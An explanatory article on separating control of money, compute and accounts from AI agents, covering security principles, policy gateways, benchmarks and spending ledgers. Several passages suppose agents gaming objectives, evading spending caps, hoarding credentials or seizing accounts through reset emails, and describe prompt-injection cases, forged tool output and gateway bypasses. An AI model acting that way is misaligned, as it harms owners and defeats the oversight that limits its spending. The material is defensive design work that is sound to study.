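# Separating control of compute, money and accounts from the AI agent that uses them

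## What is separated from what, and why

Separation of control means that an AI agent may use a resource, such as money, a rented computer or an online account, but cannot change the resource's limits, owner or recovery settings. An agent is an AI model that acts through software tools, such as by paying sellers, signing up for services or starting servers. The owner is the person or organization whose money and accounts the agent uses, and who is legally liable for what it does.

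Companies have long given human buyers a card while the finance department keeps the bank account, and they are starting to do the same with AI agents. By November 2026, the financial technology firms Ramp, Mercury, Corpay and Sunrate were giving agents corporate cards to buy supplies, book travel and pay vendors, according to the trade-press article *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* (PYMNTS, 2026). The owner's position is much the same as it was with human buyers. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) points out that the legal principal, the party on whose behalf someone acts, is still a person or an institution, and that only the operational side passes to the software. A mistaken purchase by the agent is therefore still the owner's purchase. For this reason, *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (PYMNTS, 2026) suggests that agents may not need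 money at all, only permission to spend it.

### How an agent comes to spend money and start servers

A language model by itself produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer adds software that equips it with tools for a range of discretionary actions. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, calls this software scaffolding. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, explains that the model "never runs anything on its own." The developer lists the available operations and the form their inputs must take. The model emits a structured request that names one operation and its arguments. Other software carries out the request and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next request. The loop runs until the model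 stops requesting tools.

When an agent pays $40 for a dataset, the model outputs a payment request, and a program that holds a card number submits it. The card number is a credential, a secret or signed token that lets its holder act on an account. Renting a server works the same way. A program sends the request and the owner's credential to a cloud provider, which starts a machine and bills the owner. For online accounts, the agent either logs in with a password the owner supplied or fills in a sign-up form itself.

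Even an agent with only a few tools can still do many things, because some tools are general-purpose. Developers commonly give agents a browser or a shell for running commands. An agent can use a browser to visit any shop, and a shell to use any credentials left on the machine.

A rented machine may also come with permissions of its own, and a budget measures only what the machine costs, which may have little to do with what those permissions allow. Cloud providers bundle permissions into roles, named sets that a person or a program can take on. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, observe that the same permitted request can produce a server with a narrow read-only role or one tied to a much broader identity, with identical purchase records. In their example, an agent may spend $20 on one isolated, read-only machine. The price, seller and delivery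 receipt all check out, but the agent receives an administrator's credential. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, treats launching a machine and giving it a particular role as separate permissions for this sort of reason.

It helps to split "having" a resource into five powers.

| Power | Money | Rented machines | Online account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use it | Pay a seller | Start a server and run programs on it | Log in and act |
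| Set its limit | Raise or lower the monthly cap | Decide how many machines may run, and of what kind | Decide what each login may do |
| Own it | Hold the funds and answer for the debts | Receive the provider's bill | Stand as the customer in the contract |
| Recover it | Replace a lost card or key | Reset the administrator's password | Receive the reset message by email or phone |
| Revoke access | Freeze the card | Cancel the credential and shut the machines down | Remove the login and end open sessions |

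An owner who separates control gives the agent the power in the top row and keeps the rest. Recovery is the row people forget. Suppose an agent reads its owner's mailbox to collect invoices, and password-reset messages arrive there too. The agent can then take over any account that relies on those messages, which gives it all the other powers in the column, even though nobody decided to grant them.

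*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) points out that to find out whether a user can read a file, one must check whether he has access now, whether he can change the rule about access, whether he can change the rule about who may change that rule, and so on upward. The paper calls an orderly version of this hierarchical control, in which a further authorization governs each record of authorization and the whole forms a tree. Separation of control puts the agent at a leaf of that tree, where it can use the access it has been given but can't change any authorization.

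Revoking access is difficult when a user is in the middle of a task, because letting the user finish may be unacceptable and cutting the user off may itself do damage. With rented machines, canceling the agent's credential stops it from starting new servers but does not by itself switch off those already running, which continue to add to the bill.

### Older principles and the purchasing department

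The principles behind this separation come from computer security in the 1970s and 1980s, and some come from much older bookkeeping practices, so a company's purchasing department illustrates them better than software does.

Least privilege, one of eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's tutorial, requires every program and user to work with the smallest set of privileges the job needs. For example, an employee who buys office supplies needs a card that works at stationers, with a limit of a few hundred dollars, but doesn't need the login to the company's bank. Without that login, the most she can lose is a few hundred dollars. Saltzer and Schroeder intended the principle mainly to limit damage from accident and error, so it applies even if she is honest.

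Least privilege is hard to apply to agents because the owner can't fully know in advance what access the job needs. The buyer's suppliers are known before work starts, but an agent picks its suppliers as it goes. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of recent research, attributes the problem to changes that can happen while the agent works, both in its course of action and in the conditions that govern its permissions. An owner who grants only the access he can foresee will often stop the agent halfway, and one who grants enough for every contingency has given up on least privilege. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that those who responded to NIST's notice widely agreed that the fundamental principles remain relevant to agents and will need adapting.

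Separation of privilege means requiring two keys to open a lock. The keys can go to different people, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Saltzer and Schroeder's example is the bank safe-deposit box. Purchasing departments apply the same rule when they require a second signature on a large check. Of the chief financial officers surveyed for PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026), 57% reported requiring either two approvals or a confirming call before money goes out.

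*Provable Authority* (2026), a proposed protocol for checking who may authorize what, applies the rule to an example in which a manager named Jane delegates payments to an agent, with a list of approved vendors and limits of $5,000 and $25,000. The agent pays a routine $3,800 invoice by itself. It may also propose a $50,000 transaction with a new vendor, but cannot execute it until Jane approves. Her approval covers only that transaction and does not change the standing limits. If every exception raised the limit, an agent could increase its own allowance by asking often enough.

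Separation of duty divides a process, rather than a key, among several people. David Clark and David Wilson gave the standard statement of it for computing in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), where they argued that businesses worry less about leaked secrets than about fraud and error in their records. In their example of a purchase, different people authorize the order, record the arrival of the goods, record the arrival of the invoice and authorize payment. An employee who could do all four could invent a supplier and pay it for goods that were never ordered, but would need accomplices if the steps were divided among four people. New Zealand's Serious Fraud Office still gives nearly the same advice in *Segregation of duties*, which says that staff who maintain the list of vendors may not also process invoices.

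Clark and Wilson added the rule that whoever certifies a procedure should not also execute it. For example, the person who writes the spending rules should not spend under them. An owner can break this rule without noticing, because connecting one agent to everything is so convenient. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) describes an AI that creates vendors, approves invoices and releases payments, which gives a single identity powers that financial controls have kept separate for decades. Splitting the work between several agents may help less than it appears to. Clark and Wilson's scheme relies on employees seldom conspiring, but two copies of one model, the first placing orders and the second approving them, could both accept the same false invoice without conspiring.

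*The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes the failure of that name at the timesharing company Tymshare. The operating system allowed a compiler, a program that translates other programs, to write files in a system directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The compiler also let each user name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records. Hardy concluded that the compiler "serves two masters": it had authority from both the company and the user, and no way to indicate which it was using for each act.

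A clerk could be in the same position as the compiler. He is authorized to sign payments from the company's account, and any employee may give him a payment form. An employee with no authority to pay anyone names her own firm as the payee. Without any bribery or forgery, the clerk signs the form and the bank pays her firm because the signature is valid.

Tymshare first tried letting the compiler declare which of two authorities it was using, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that identify a thing and authorize its use. In the purchasing department, each employee would submit the form with a voucher drawn on her own budget, which an employee without a budget could not do. The clerk could spend only the voucher he was given.

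### Three kinds of failure under one allowance

Suppose a laboratory (the owner) gives an agent $500 a month to buy datasets and rent machines. The laboratory intends the $500 as a hard cap, meaning that any spending beyond it is refused, not just reported in an alert. How useful the cap is depends on what goes wrong.

The agent may make a mistake, such as leaving a rented machine running after cleaning a dataset or repeating a payment that seemed to fail. A hard cap of $500 works very well against such mistakes because it limits the loss to that amount, but it doesn't improve the agent's purchasing decisions. A cap also restricts only the amount spent, so an agent can stay under it and still exceed its authority. PYMNTS gives the example of a company that has approved a renewal with a named supplier. The approval doesn't cover buying from another seller, even at a lower price.

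Somebody else's text may also hijack the agent. The usual method is prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material that the model will read. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in 2025, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in his CV telling the recruiter's model to approve him for interview. This is Hardy's problem again, but Hardy could repair the system around his compiler, whereas David C thinks the flaw in language models may never be fully mitigated. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and so draws no inherent line between instructions and data.

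*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how a harmless request can lead to a payment the user never asked for. A user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the payment request to a second agent that handles finance, but leaves out the restriction that the job was only to read. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment goes through. The payment service can verify who is calling, but it can't detect that a stranger's message prompted the call.

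The laboratory's cap limits an attacker to whatever is left of the month's $500, plus another $500 the next month if no one notices. David C advises designers to assume the worst case, that the attacker has direct access to every tool the agent has, and to rely on safeguards outside the model. The cap will not detect the theft. *SoK: Blockchain Agent-to-Agent Payments* (2026), a survey of payments between agents, stresses that a compromised agent's transactions can satisfy every rule, and that a series of individually valid payments may still violate the limits the owner intended, through repetition, splitting or timing. Worse, an attacker may get the agent to reveal the credential itself, which *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (2026) identifies as a danger for any agent that holds wallet keys or account secrets. The thief can then spend without the agent, so only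 a limit attached to the credential still applies.

The remaining possibility is that an agent nobody has interfered with pursues aims its owner does not share. NIST lists this risk from uncompromised models separately from hijacking, and mentions specification gaming, in which a model meets the literal terms of its objective but defeats the purpose. The laboratory's agent, told to raise a test score, might buy the test's answers as a "dataset" for $30. The cap would not prevent this, because the price is well within the allowance. The cap does help against an agent that wants more computing than $500 will buy. But unlike an agent that overspends by mistake, this one has a reason to get around the cap, and it may have months to look for a way. It can also accumulate resources, because the datasets, accounts and credentials it buys remain when the allowance resets each month. Zhu and Wang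 consider a case in which the seller refunds a purchase without canceling the credential it supplied, so the money returns to the budget and the agent keeps the power the credential gives it.

### Two tests

These differences suggest two tests for any mechanism that is supposed to hold the laboratory's agent to its $500.

Can the agent change the limit, either directly or through the indirect routes in O'Hara's case? Those routes are the settings page, the administrator's password, the mailbox that receives reset messages, and the colleague who approves whatever he is sent. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a design for systems in which agents delegate to other agents, describes a good answer. The system sets the limits when a session begins, and the agent cannot negotiate them. Infrastructure outside the agent tracks usage, and a limit can only go down as authority passes from one agent to the next.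 An instruction in the agent's prompt to stay under $500 would not qualify, because written instructions alone do not bind an agent.

A limit on one path to a resource is not enough if the agent can get the same resource by another. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, but a cap on one card checks only spending on that card. The laboratory may also have a cloud account that it pays by invoice, or research credits from a provider. In one of Zhu and Wang's cases, an agent is allowed one active worker, but four aliases each enroll a free one. A spending limit would not prevent this because no money is spent. Other paths may lead outside the owner's accounts.

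A mechanism can pass either test and fail the other. If the laboratory's agent cannot change the cap on its card but can open a free account elsewhere, the cap holds but the agent can still get its extra machine. If the laboratory blocks every other way to get the machine but leaves the administrator's password in a file that the agent can read, the agent can use the password to raise the $500 cap.

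## Where a spending limit is checked

The laboratory can put its $500 limit in four places. It can write the limit into the agent's instructions, build it into the payment tool that the agent calls, keep it in a separate policy service that approves or refuses each call, or set it with the bank, wallet or cloud provider that carries out the action. The check depends on different people and different facts in each place.

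| Place | Who can alter the limit | Facts available to the check | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's instructions | The laboratory and, in effect, anyone whose text the model reads | The model's own estimate of what it has spent | The model miscounts, ignores the limit or accepts an argument against it |
| Payment tool | The tool's developer, and the agent if it can edit files on the same machine | The amount and payee in calls to that tool | The developer left the check out, or the agent pays some other way |
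| Policy service | The laboratory's administrator | The details of each call that reaches it, and any records it looks up | A call goes around it, or a fact it relies on is false |
| Bank, wallet or cloud provider | Anyone who can log in to the account's settings | The actual charge and payee, for every use of the account | It doesn't know what the payment was for, and its limit doesn't cover other accounts |

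### The agent's instructions

A spending limit written in the agent's instructions is the easiest kind to add and the weakest. Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget*, using agents that repaired faulty programs. They measured spending in tokens, the fragments of text by which model providers bill. When the instructions stated a budget of 1,532 tokens and nothing enforced it, the agent used an average of 9,281 per run, about six times the limit. That was only about 8% less than the 10,088 it used with no stated budget. When software stopped each run at the cap, the average fell to about 600, whether or not the agent knew of the cap, but the agent repaired 53.5% of the programs instead of 73.5%.

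The agent may not have ignored the budget on purpose, since it received no running count of its tokens in the unenforced runs. It was also an open model small enough to run without specialized chips, so a leading commercial model might do better. But *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that five frontier agents were also too optimistic about their budgets, and kept spending on tasks unlikely to succeed instead of warning the user.

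An agent is less likely to follow its instructions when someone is trying to make it break them. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested 15 models against eight attacks based on real incidents. Some models refused every attack, but one refused only 38% and the most expensive model refused half.

### Policy Cards

An owner might hope that stating the rules more exactly would make them more effective. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a standard file for them in JSON, a common format for structured data. Each rule names an actor, an action, a resource, a condition and an effect, which is to allow the action, deny it or refer it to a person. The file also lists what the system must log and any approved exceptions, with their expiry dates.

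One of Mavračić's examples is an agent that makes payments for a retail bank. Its card allows a payment of up to 2,000 if the customer has passed an identity check, the risk score is below 0.70 and the payee is not new, among other conditions. A person must approve any payment of 1,000 or more to a new payee and any payment with a higher risk score. The card denies the payment if the customer has not passed the identity check or appears on a sanctions list. None of these three printed rules covers an ordinary payment of 500 to a new payee, so the outcome depends on what the program that reads the card does when no rule applies.

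A more serious objection is that a rule file enforces nothing unless something outside the agent reads it. Mavračić writes that the card "sits with the agent", and expects agents to check their own actions against it. But this check is only an instruction to the agent, and injected text that causes it to make a payment may also cause it to conclude that the card permits the payment. The software that validates a card checks that the file is complete and consistent, not that the agent obeys it. Mavračić also assigns enforcement to gateways, programs that stand between the agent and the systems it acts on, but leaves it to future work to translate cards into languages that existing policy engines can run. Until an owner connects a card to such an engine, the card is mainly useful to people such as compliance staff, who can keep the rules in one file with a version history, and auditors, who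 can compare the logs with it.

### The payment tool

A developer can add a line to the payment program that refuses any amount over $500. Injected text cannot override that line, but the developer has to remember to write it. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets, drawn from the public issue trackers of 21 software projects for building agents. Across these and 47 related reports, the most common cause was a loop that kept retrying a call, and 12 of the reports concerned software that offered no way to set a spending cap. The most expensive case cost one user about $2,150. Khan searched specifically for such complaints, so the collection shows that overruns recur in unrelated projects but not how common they are.

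A spending check inside the payment tool also tends to run on the same machine as the agent. An agent with shell access may be able to edit the payment program, or pay without it by using a card number left in the program's settings. Khan, who wrote a cap of this kind, accepts that code outside the cap can always bypass it.

### A separate policy service

A policy service moves the rule to another machine. The agent's call goes to a gateway, which forwards it only if the rule permits it. In Kodathala's design, the gateway runs on a host for which the agent has no credentials, so the agent cannot read or change the rule. AWS sells a gateway that blocks every call by default, and customers write policies that allow particular tools under particular conditions.

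In an example from AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a company wants only a user named John to issue refunds, and only up to $500. Its rule, written in the policy language Cedar, permits a call to the refund tool if the user is John and the amount is less than 500. In a test request that AWS supplies for a similar rule, an agent calls the refund tool with an order number, an amount of 750 and the reason "Defective product." The user's identity comes from a login token, while the other details come from the agent's call. Because 750 is over the limit, the gateway refuses the call and the refund tool never runs. The rule would also refuse a refund of exactly $500, which the company meant to allow.

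The service can rely on this amount, even though the agent wrote it, provided the tool pays out exactly what the call states. If the agent writes 450 to get past the rule, the customer gets $450. The order number and the reason have no similar protection. The agent may cite an order that doesn't exist, and the rule can't detect this by itself because the only context AWS gives it is the call's input.

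Even the amount in a tool call is unreliable if it only describes the purchase and doesn't determine what is charged. Suppose the laboratory's agent calls a tool that buys whatever is in a shopping basket, and reports the total as $480 when the basket really costs $700. A rule that checks the reported total against a $500 limit will approve the $700 payment. The agent may have misread the page, or the page may have contained an injected instruction to report a lower price.

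The service that checks a spending limit has to get each fact from whoever holds it. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a shop that sends refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. The check looks up the order in the shop's records and ignores anything the agent says about how the customer paid. For a purchase, the price should come from the seller's authenticated checkout. The payment company Adyen asks the merchant's server to confirm the stock and calculate the total when an agent opens a checkout session. A wallet can also fetch the checkout directly from the merchant and discard the agent's description of the basket. Google's payment protocol for agents requires the merchant to sign the checkout, but *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out that the signature does not show that the basket matched the person's request.

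A fact may also change between the check and the payment, for example if the seller raises the price. *A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce* (Sfiris, 2026) presents a prototype that compares the facts behind an approval with the current facts before acting on it. In seven simulated cases, the prototype permitted an action, then required a new decision after the price, stock or another relevant condition changed. *Provable Authority* proposes a similar check at the moment of payment. The approval covers a digest, a short code computed from the payer, payee, amount and other details, so that any material change produces a different code. The program that submits the payment recomputes the digest from the actual payment instruction and stops if the two codes differ.

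A spending limit checked at a gateway doesn't help if the agent can avoid the gateway. When Kodathala left an agent's built-in shell, file and web tools switched on, the model used them to perform the sensitive action and never called the gateway. The owner therefore has to disable any tools that overlap with the gateway's. Kodathala's gateway can also hold the secrets an action needs, such as a card number, and release them only for approved calls, so a payment attempted by another route would lack the card number.

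### The Open Agent Passport

The Open Agent Passport, described in *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026), splits the check between a hook in the software that runs the agent and a policy engine. A passport is a signed file that lists what an agent may do and within what limits, such as $5,000 per payment and $25,000 a day. The hook holds each tool call until the engine has checked it. The engine checks that the passport is active and covers this type of action, that a policy for the action exists, that the passport meets the policy's standard of identity verification, and that the call breaks none of the policy's rules. If any check fails, or the hook cannot reach the engine, the hook blocks the call. Under a limit of $100 per payment, for example, the engine refuses a $500 charge even if an attacker has led the model to treat the charge as legitimate. The median decision takes 53 milliseconds.

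The agent cannot rewrite a signed passport, but whoever controls the software that runs the agent can remove the hook. The engine also checks each call separately, so it would need a running count to detect a large payment split into small ones.

### The APort Vault benchmark

Uchibeke founded APort Technologies, which develops the passport software and ran a public contest to test it. Between March and August 2026, contestants competed for a $6,500 prize pool by trying to persuade an AI agent at a simulated bank to make payments its policy did not permit. They produced 4,371 usable attacks in 1,128 sessions.

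In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) then replayed the attacks against 14 models from eight companies, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Some runs used only the contestant's last message, and others used the whole sequence. The benchmark compares an architecture in which the bank carried out any transfer the model requested with one in which a policy engine first checked the transfer against the passport. Both used the same models, prompts and settings. A total of 225,964 runs finished.

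Each attack belonged to one of five policy levels.

| Level | What the passport allows | Which transfers count as unpermitted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to $50,000 to any recipient | None, because the policy allows every recipient |
| 2 | Up to $2,500 to three approved recipients | Any to another recipient |
| 3 | Up to $500 to one approved recipient, with a daily cap | Any to another recipient |
| 4 | Up to $1,000 to one approved recipient, with caps and required audit codes | Any to another recipient |
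| 5 | No payments | Any |

Only Levels 2 to 4 measure failure, because only their policies allow some recipients and forbid others. At Level 1, sending money to a stranger is correct behavior. At Level 5, the engine refuses every payment by design. The prompt there instructed the model to call the transfer tool because a guard would intercept the call, so a model that requested a transfer was following instructions. Uchibeke's earlier paper contrasted a 74.6% success rate for attackers at Level 1 with 0% at Level 5, but that gap mostly reflects the difference between a policy that allows nearly everything and one that allows nothing.

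At Levels 2 to 4, the models paid a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs (about 0.18%) without the policy engine, and in none of 69,297 runs with it. Payments still succeeded in 25,370 of the runs with the engine, so it was not simply blocking everything.

A program that compares a recipient with a list should score zero, so the result mainly confirms that the program worked. The 140 failures are more informative. They came from only 24 of 790 sessions, and in 112 of them contestants pasted in fake output from the bank's tool for verifying recipients. Seven of the 14 models paid after reading such a forgery. The engine did not take the conversation as input, so the forgery had no effect on it.

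The benchmark is better evidence for lists of approved recipients than for spending limits. At Levels 2 to 4, it counts a payment as unpermitted if the money goes to the wrong recipient, not if the amount is too large. The engine refused 187 transfers at these levels, 148 because of the recipient and only 13 because they broke a limit. Level 3 has the same $500 limit as the laboratory, but the models requested only six transfers at that level with the engine in place.

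The simulated bank had one transfer tool, and in the second architecture every transfer went through the engine. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether an agent could change its passport or find another way to pay. It also doesn't include ordinary customers, so it doesn't measure how many legitimate payments the engine would refuse. Other experiments suggest that such refusals matter. In a banking test, Kodathala's gateway stopped all seven payments and other calls that attackers had prompted, but it also stopped one legitimate first payment to a new payee. In *APEX* (2026), a research prototype, a spending policy cut total spending from $550 to $400, but only 52.8% of legitimate requests succeeded.

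Uchibeke ran each combination of attack and settings only once, and used an engine that was stricter at Level 4 than the published policy. The contestants were volunteers competing for modest prizes, so professional thieves might do better. Uchibeke also designed, ran and analyzed the test, which was of a product from Uchibeke's own company. However, the count of unpermitted transfers comes directly from the recorded payments and doesn't rely on anyone's judgment, and Uchibeke released the data so that others can repeat the count.

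### The bank, wallet or cloud provider

A payment from the laboratory's account has to go through the company that holds the account, whatever tool the agent uses. Khan notes that code on the customer's side cannot bypass a cap on a provider's own servers, so the cap still applies if the agent avoids the policy service or a thief has the card number. The company also knows the real amount, because it makes the charge. A limit can also be part of the payment credential. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* describes a one-time permission to charge a payment method up to a maximum amount.

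But the cap works only as long as the agent doesn't have the login for the account's settings. The bank's records may show that $480 went to a data seller, but not that the laboratory wanted a different dataset. Khan points out that one provider's cap doesn't limit spending at the others. If the laboratory sets a $500 cap with each of three cloud providers, the agent can spend $1,500.

The laboratory can set the $500 cap at the bank and have the policy service check the seller and the contents of the basket. An agent that gets around the policy service could then buy the wrong dataset, but it could not spend more than $500 from that account.

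## How a spending cap is counted

Wherever the laboratory puts its $500 limit, something has to keep a running total of spending, and simultaneous payments can make that total wrong. Suppose the agent has the whole $500 left and starts two $300 payments at the same moment, one for a dataset and one for a rented machine. Each payment program reads the balance, finds $500 and goes ahead, so the agent spends $600. The records may not show the overspending, because each program subtracts $300 from the $500 it read and writes down $200 left, when the laboratory is actually $100 over. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes the same problem when two machines lose contact and each spends from its own copy of the balance, and the final figure still looks valid after the copies merge.

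Agents that share a budget can exceed it if one reads the balance before another's spending has changed it. Khan attributed 11 of the 110 reports in the overrun catalog to agents that split work among several sub-agents, and then reproduced the problem. Three sub-agents shared a budget of 60 millionths of a dollar, and each made one model call costing 23. All three checked the budget before any of them had spent, and together they spent 69. They overspent in all 30 trials, but never when a lock let only one sub-agent at a time check the budget and set money aside. The trials were nearly identical, so they show that this kind of overspending can happen but not how often it does in practice.

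A program can also count payments too late. *APEX* computes the day's spending from payments that have settled or whose payment tokens the agent has already used. Under that rule alone, the total omits payments still in progress.

### Reserving before paying

The remedy is to reserve the money before trying to spend it. The ledger checks that the amount fits within the budget and reserves it in one indivisible operation, so no other request can read or change the total in between. The payment program then attempts the payment. If the payment succeeds, the ledger records the actual charge as settled and releases any unused part of the reservation. If the payment has definitely failed, the ledger releases the whole reservation.

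| Event | Settled | Reserved | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| The month begins | $0 | $0 | $500 |
| The agent reserves $300 for the dataset | $0 | $300 | $200 |
| The agent requests $300 for the machine, and the ledger refuses | $0 | $300 | $200 |
| The seller makes a final charge of $280 for the dataset | $280 | $0 | $220 |
| The agent reserves $200 for a smaller machine | $280 | $200 | $20 |
| The provider confirms that it has no machine and will not charge | $280 | $0 | $220 |

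The ledger must keep the settled amount *S* plus the reserved amount *R* within the budget *B*, so that *S* + *R* ≤ *B*. It accepts a new reservation of *q* only if *S* + *R* + *q* ≤ *B*. Settling that payment for *c*, where *c* ≤ *q*, changes the sum by *c* − *q*, which is never positive, and releasing the reservation lowers the sum by *q*, so none of these steps can push the sum above *B*.

But the invariant covers only the figures in the ledger. It limits real spending only if every charge has a reservation and does not exceed it.

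A reservation therefore has to cover the largest possible payment, which ties up money. The price of a call to a language model depends on how much the model writes, and Khan's default method reserved four to six times the actual cost. A business that prepays for 1,000 sessions a day at an average of $0.50 might have to commit $3,000 to cover $500 of use. In the race experiment, each sub-agent reserved 31, so the lock let only one proceed, although two calls would have cost 46 in total, within the budget of 60. Even a generous reservation may be too small for models that reason at length before answering, because providers bill for hidden reasoning that the usual output limit does not restrict.

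### Lost replies and repeated requests

Until the provider reports back, the laboratory can't tell a slow payment from a failed one. Suppose two sub-agents have $250 each, and the second spends its share. The first sends a payment of $250 but gets no reply, so after a minute the controlling program assumes the payment failed and returns the $250 to the budget. The second sub-agent spends that too, and then the first payment completes. The laboratory has paid $750 instead of $500. Zhu and Wang give this example with counts of payments instead of dollars, and point out that no timeout is long enough to prevent it.

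Their rule is to keep the reservation until there is either an authenticated receipt or proof that the payment did not happen and no longer can. If neither ever comes, the ledger writes the money off for good. Their ledger accordingly has more columns than the table above:

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued.

Money in transit is moving from one agent's budget to another's. Quarantined money covers payments that may or may not have gone out, committed money has been spent, and forfeited money has been written off. This scheme can leave part of a budget unusable, but it prevents the agent from spending the same $250 twice.

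An agent that gets no reply may also try again. If the payment was for $200, both attempts fit within the $500 cap, and the laboratory pays $400 for one dataset. The usual protection is an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same across retries so the provider can recognize a repeat and pay only once. The retry then needs no second reservation. But if the agent's software restarts and sends the order again under a new key, the provider has no reason to treat it as a repeat. A key also doesn't stop two different payments from drawing on the same money, so the key and the reservation have to refer to each other.

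### Charges that differ from the reservation

Two payments of $250 use up a $500 cap exactly, but a 2% fee on each brings the total to $510. The ledger should have reserved $255 for each payment, which would have made it reject the second.

Card payments can exceed their reservation by much more. A seller often authorizes an amount first, which holds the buyer's funds, and captures it later, which takes the money. *HoldSpec* (Sharma, 2026) compares the published rules of two companies that process payments for sellers. Adyen does not let a seller capture more than the authorized amount, but Stripe offers an option to exceed it, generally by up to 15% and in some lines of business by up to 30%. A $300 hold could therefore become a charge of $345 or $390. The buyer doesn't choose the seller's payment company, so unless the card has a limit that stops the excess, the laboratory has to reserve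 for the worst case. If it reserves an extra 30%, its $500 covers only about $384 of authorizations.

A seller may also capture less than the hold, such as $120 of $300 for a first parcel. By default, both companies then cancel the remaining $180, and the laboratory can reuse it. But a seller that uses Stripe's option for multiple captures can make up to 50 captures before the final one, so a ledger that frees the $180 after the first capture will let the agent spend money the seller can still take. An idempotency key doesn't prevent this, because the second capture is not a repeat of the first. Waiting for the hold to expire is not entirely safe either, because a capture after the deadline may be rejected or may go through with a fee. Sharma worked from documentation and did not test the companies' live systems.

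Whether a refund restores the agent's budget depends on whether the cap limits total purchases or net spending. Suppose the agent buys a dataset for $300 and returns it for a full refund. If the refund restores the budget, the agent can make purchases worth thousands of dollars in a month while never being more than $500 out of pocket. If it doesn't, the returned dataset still uses up $300 of the $500 allowance. Either rule may suit an owner, but if refunds do restore the budget, the ledger should add the money back only when it arrives, not when the seller promises it. A refund also doesn't undo an earlier breach of the cap. Zhu and Wang note that a refund can itself fail or cost money, and treat it as a further transaction with its own authorization.

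### Sub-agents and small payments

An owner can prevent races between sub-agents by giving each a fixed share. The laboratory might split its $500 into five shares of $100, but then a sub-agent that needs $150 has to stop even if the other four are idle. When Khan divided the budget of 60 equally among three sub-agents, each got 20 but had to reserve 31, so none could make a call. A shared pool with reservations avoids this but can divide calls unevenly. In another of Khan's tests, four sub-agents drew on one pool and completed 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls. A pool also requires the sub-agents to stay in contact with the ledger. Zhu and Wang prove that if a network failure separates two groups of sub-agents, letting both spend a dollar that neither owns risks an overspend.

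Limiting what each sub-agent may buy does not divide the budget among them. If an agent gives two sub-agents copies of its permission to buy datasets, neither copy allows more than the original, but both sub-agents may spend the same last dollar. Budgets can also grow by mistake when sub-agents combine their work. If two sub-agents each pass a third a reference to the same $200, a ledger that adds the two figures gives the third $400.

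A limit on each payment does not cap total spending. Under a limit of $100 per payment, an agent can make 50 payments of $99 and spend $4,950. A cap of $500 per calendar month still allows the agent to spend $500 on October 31 and another $500 on November 1. The ledger can prevent this by counting spending over the previous 30 days instead.

### The ledger in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proves that a ledger can keep actual charges within a budget, under stated conditions. In its design, an agent must attach to each action a mathematical proof that the action respects the agreed terms. A program called the Airlock checks the proof before acting, and only the Airlock holds the payment credentials.

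To make a payment, the Airlock first writes a ledger entry with a new identifier, the payee and a spending limit. Only then does it ask the payment provider to issue an instruction with that limit, such as a single-use virtual card. For payment *j*, let *r*ⱼ be the limit in the ledger, *u*ⱼ the limit the provider has issued and *a*ⱼ the total the provider has charged. The argument requires that, for every payment and at every moment,

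*a*ⱼ ≤ *u*ⱼ ≤ *r*ⱼ.

Adding these up over all payments gives

Σ*a*ⱼ ≤ Σ*r*ⱼ ≤ *B*,

so charges stay within the budget as long as the ledger's entries do. A new payment with limit *q* is acceptable if Σ*r*ⱼ + *q* ≤ *B*.

The Airlock ensures *u*ⱼ ≤ *r*ⱼ through what Ciliberto and colleagues call the reservation discipline. It records every entry before requesting the instruction, never removes or lowers an entry, and reuses the identifier when it retries. Nobody else can issue instructions, and issued limits never change. The provider must ensure *a*ⱼ ≤ *u*ⱼ by keeping all charges under an instruction, including fees and retries, within its limit and accepting no charge without an instruction. If a provider allows a tolerance, such as Stripe's 15%, the Airlock has to record the limit plus the tolerance.

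This ledger is stricter than the one in the table because its entries never go down. The dataset that cost $280 would count as $300 for the rest of the contract, leaving $200 to spend instead of $220, but the Airlock never has to determine whether a charge is final. The ledger also covers charges that arrive after the contract ends, even if the Airlock has stopped running, provided nobody can issue new instructions and the provider still respects the old limits. One ledger can cover several providers, so the laboratory wouldn't need a separate $500 cap at each.

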